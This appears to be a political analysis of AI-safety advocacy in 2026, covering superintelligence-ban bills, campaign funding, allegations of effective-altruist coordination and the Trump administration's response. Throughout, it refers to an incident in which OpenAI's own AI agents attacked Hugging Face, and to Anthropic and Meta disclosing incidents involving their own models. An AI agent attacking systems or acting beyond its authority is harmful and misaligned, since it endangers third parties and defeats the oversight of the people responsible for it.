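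State legislators also responded to the summer's incidents. On 3 September the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called the incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Coxon used the same phrase five days later, but it is so common in writing about AI risk that the match is not evidence of shared talking points.

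### What the incident changed

Philanthropists had funded work on AI risk since 2015, so their money alone cannot explain a change that took a few weeks. The incident also provided evidence that no institute could. OpenAI had good reason to play down an attack by its own agents, so its admission was hard to dismiss as speculation by a funded advocate. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents involving their own models. Sanders's office gave these disclosures as the reason for his bill, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

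Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who shares the safety groups' concerns, quotes an account by Nate Soares of MIRI, which wants to halt AI development. Soares says he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, his meeting with one representative grew until about six members had come through the room, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" This fits Haas's theory, which predicts that officials will seek advice after a shock.

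Soon after the incident, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. Three of its five witnesses came from the AI safety network: the president of METR, the head of Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The incident created the demand for experts on runaway agents, but it did not determine which experts would be asked. The network employed most of the people who had studied such agents.

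Mowshowitz reports that one lawmaker, Casar, was already convinced of the danger before the incident by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one September week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

### What earlier funding had made ready

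METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation five weeks after the disclosure. Few organisations could have done this, and Redwood had grown large partly through Coefficient's funding. Donors could not have foreseen this attack, but some had worried about attacks like it and had funded people who could investigate one.

The employees' letter appeared only a week after the disclosure. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, had sponsored both of Scott Wiener's California bills and so had experienced campaigners.

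METR and Redwood are research organisations, whereas Encode AI campaigns for laws. CSET and RAND, the think tanks that were prominent in 2022 and 2023, barely appear in published accounts of the 2026 bills.

The campaign groups may also be more closely linked than they appear. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August and recruits students for walkouts, names no donors and shares a strategist with the Center for AI Safety. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, alleges that employees of the same centre set up Humans First, a conservative group that lobbies for AI regulation. If both reports are right, an official who heard from students and from Trump supporters could have been hearing from the same network.

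### ControlAI and the two bans

ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, worked on both bans. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, reported that the group "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". Wired reported that its American division "provided input" on the American bill. *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (Ji, 2026), a hostile newsletter article, first claimed that ControlAI had drafted both bills, but a later correction follows the TIME and Wired accounts.

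The British plan predated the Hugging Face incident. On 15 June, Des Browne, a former defence secretary who advises ControlAI, argued that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. Sobel's bill follows the same sequence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* states that the group drafted it with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg. Sobel thanked the group in the House of Commons, although Ji found that his press materials did not name ControlAI as the author.

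The American bill is more independent of ControlAI. The group's founder, Miotti, explains in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* that it shared its own draft with congressional offices of both parties. That draft would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue. Sanders and Casar instead proposed pausing advanced AI in general. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold for the pause at 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

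Ji and RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) both point to ControlAI's only publicly named funder, Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic. A financial motive seems unlikely, because the pause would stop Anthropic from training its best models. Tallinn has also funded work on extinction risk for years, so his support for ControlAI looks more like selective amplification.

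ControlAI could not win over the British government, even with a finished bill and a recent scare. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made training such models illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill will next be debated on 13 November and will probably make little progress without government support.

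### The money on both sides

Super PACs, a type of American political committee, can spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors. Nonprofits called 501(c)(4)s can keep their donors secret, so a donor can fund a super PAC anonymously by giving through one. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* describes how Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards, passes money to its three super PACs this way. Anthropic is its only disclosed donor, but the company barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections, so the super PACs' money from Public First Action must have come from other donors.

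| Recipient | Donor | Sum | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20M | Not for influencing federal elections |
| Public First Action | Undisclosed | At least $5.5M | Passed on to its super PACs |
| A Public First super PAC | Michael Cohen, AI policy researcher | $500,000 | Largest disclosed individual donor |
| Candidates | Anthropic employees | Over $880,000 | 302 donations by the end of March 2026 |
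| Candidates | OpenAI employees | Over $300,000 | 162 donations in the same filings |
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, other investors | Millions of dollars | The super PAC names all its donors |

Leading the Future opposes candidates who want stricter AI laws. It is more open about its donors than its rival, but it funds a nonprofit, Build American AI, that probably has undisclosed donors. People at OpenAI are on both sides. Many of the OpenAI employees who give the most to candidates seem to work on safety, while the company's president funds the campaign against regulation.

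The employees' donations are small compared with the $25 million that AI-related super PACs had spent on races by May. But candidates control direct donations themselves, and Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* considers this a large advantage. The top recipients of Anthropic employees' money were Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Wiener. Both had sponsored their laws before these donations, so the donors were rewarding positions the two already held.

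Safety groups may receive much more money. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects share sales to make many AI lab employees rich within a year, and warns that only a handful of safety groups in Washington are ready to receive their donations. He describes how one of these groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan because a draft bill she wrote with Obernolte would have overridden many state AI laws. The draft would also have created a federal version of the strongest state safety rules. Leicht, who liked the draft, fears that such attacks will discourage other politicians from proposing compromises.

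### Did effective altruists coordinate the campaign?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claims to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It treats the bills, the letter, the METR report, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay as stages of one campaign.

| Kind of evidence | The Stanford Review's examples | What it supports |
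|---|---|---|
| Shared funding | The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute have both funded Encode AI and Redwood Research | A few donors helped several of the groups to grow |
| Shared history | Leaders of METR, Redwood and Guidelight have had accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2014 or 2015; an investigator of the attack once worked at Coefficient | Many of the people knew one another or had similar views |
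| Joint action | Two nonprofits organised the letter; The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his warning; Encode AI's general counsel shared the post within 15 minutes | The letter had organisers, and Coxon prepared his announcement with a newspaper and perhaps with allies |

Most of the evidence in the Stanford Review article concerns funding and history. These links are real, but they would exist whether the people involved had planned the summer's events together or had each reacted to the same news. The evidence of joint action is better, and it shows that Coxon's warning was less spontaneous than it may have looked to readers. But newspapers routinely agree a publication time with the person they interview. The article cites no message or meeting that connects Coxon's announcement to Amodei's essay, or either of them to the bills.

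The article also notes that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign committee and first for Obernolte's. American law bars companies from giving directly to federal candidates, so this ranking presumably counts employees' donations. Lieu's bill would place new duties on Anthropic, so it would be odd if the donations were meant to secure it.

The supposed conspirators disagreed with one another in public. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Miotti argued that the slower pace Amodei wanted would do nothing to prevent extinction. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, though The Standard's *Effective Altruism* describes his close personal ties to the movement. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, run companies that compete with his.

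Defenders of the campaign have replies of varying quality. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no fake grassroots campaign could have won Coxon's post 100 million views in a day. Those views show real public interest, but a planned announcement can attract that too. Mowshowitz makes a stronger case against the idea that the warnings were marketing for AI companies, on the grounds that the companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction and the most worried employees often resign before they speak. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), members of the movement answer that it has no leader, but the open letter shows that a movement can coordinate without one.

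Obsolete also gives an example of direct evidence of orchestration. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that an agency working for Build American AI was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per video to spread a message about the threat from Chinese AI. Comparable records of the slowdown campaign, showing an offer, a price and a client, would greatly strengthen The Stanford Review's case. Its existing evidence supports the more modest claim that a well-connected network had prepared for a chance to be heard and acted quickly when it came.

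### Why access to Trump counted for more

The order that Trump postponed in May would have let companies submit new models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. It followed the arrival of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Officials had negotiated the text for weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI favoured it. More than 60 Trump supporters had asked for something stricter in a letter from Humans First. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

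*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump changed his mind on the day he was due to sign the order, while executives were travelling to the ceremony. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had called him to object. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing. The short gap between the calls and the decision is strong evidence that the calls mattered. Trump may already have been uneasy, since his chief of staff had publicly rebuked an adviser the week before for suggesting a licensing system.

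Musk's experience suggests that access to Trump alone was not enough. In May he asked Trump to drop a rule and succeeded. In September he joined Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis in supporting a slower pace, and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". Trump then told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, though he seemed to be using the word to mean AI in general. Musk presumably had much the same access both times, but in May he wanted something Trump was already inclined to do. This favours decision-maker demand as the main explanation for both outcomes.

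The accord of 29 September also fits this reading. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so the companies could have made the same promises without Trump. The Hugging Face attack and the executives' appeals probably made him want to be seen to act, but he chose an accord that placed no legal limit on development. Drafts of it would show whether the companies had asked for more.

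OpenAI and Anthropic also backed two California bills on outside assessment: SB 813, which proposed state-approved private bodies to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which proposed a public register of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the Hugging Face attack cannot have inspired them. The companies' support suggests that they do not resist every outside check, although a private assessor may suit them better than a state regulator with the power to halt a release.

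Landes reports that the Senate and House versions of the superintelligence ban were still in committee after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. The new Congress will be a better test than anything in 2026, because many decision-makers will be different while the experts, the donors and the record of the incident will be much the same.
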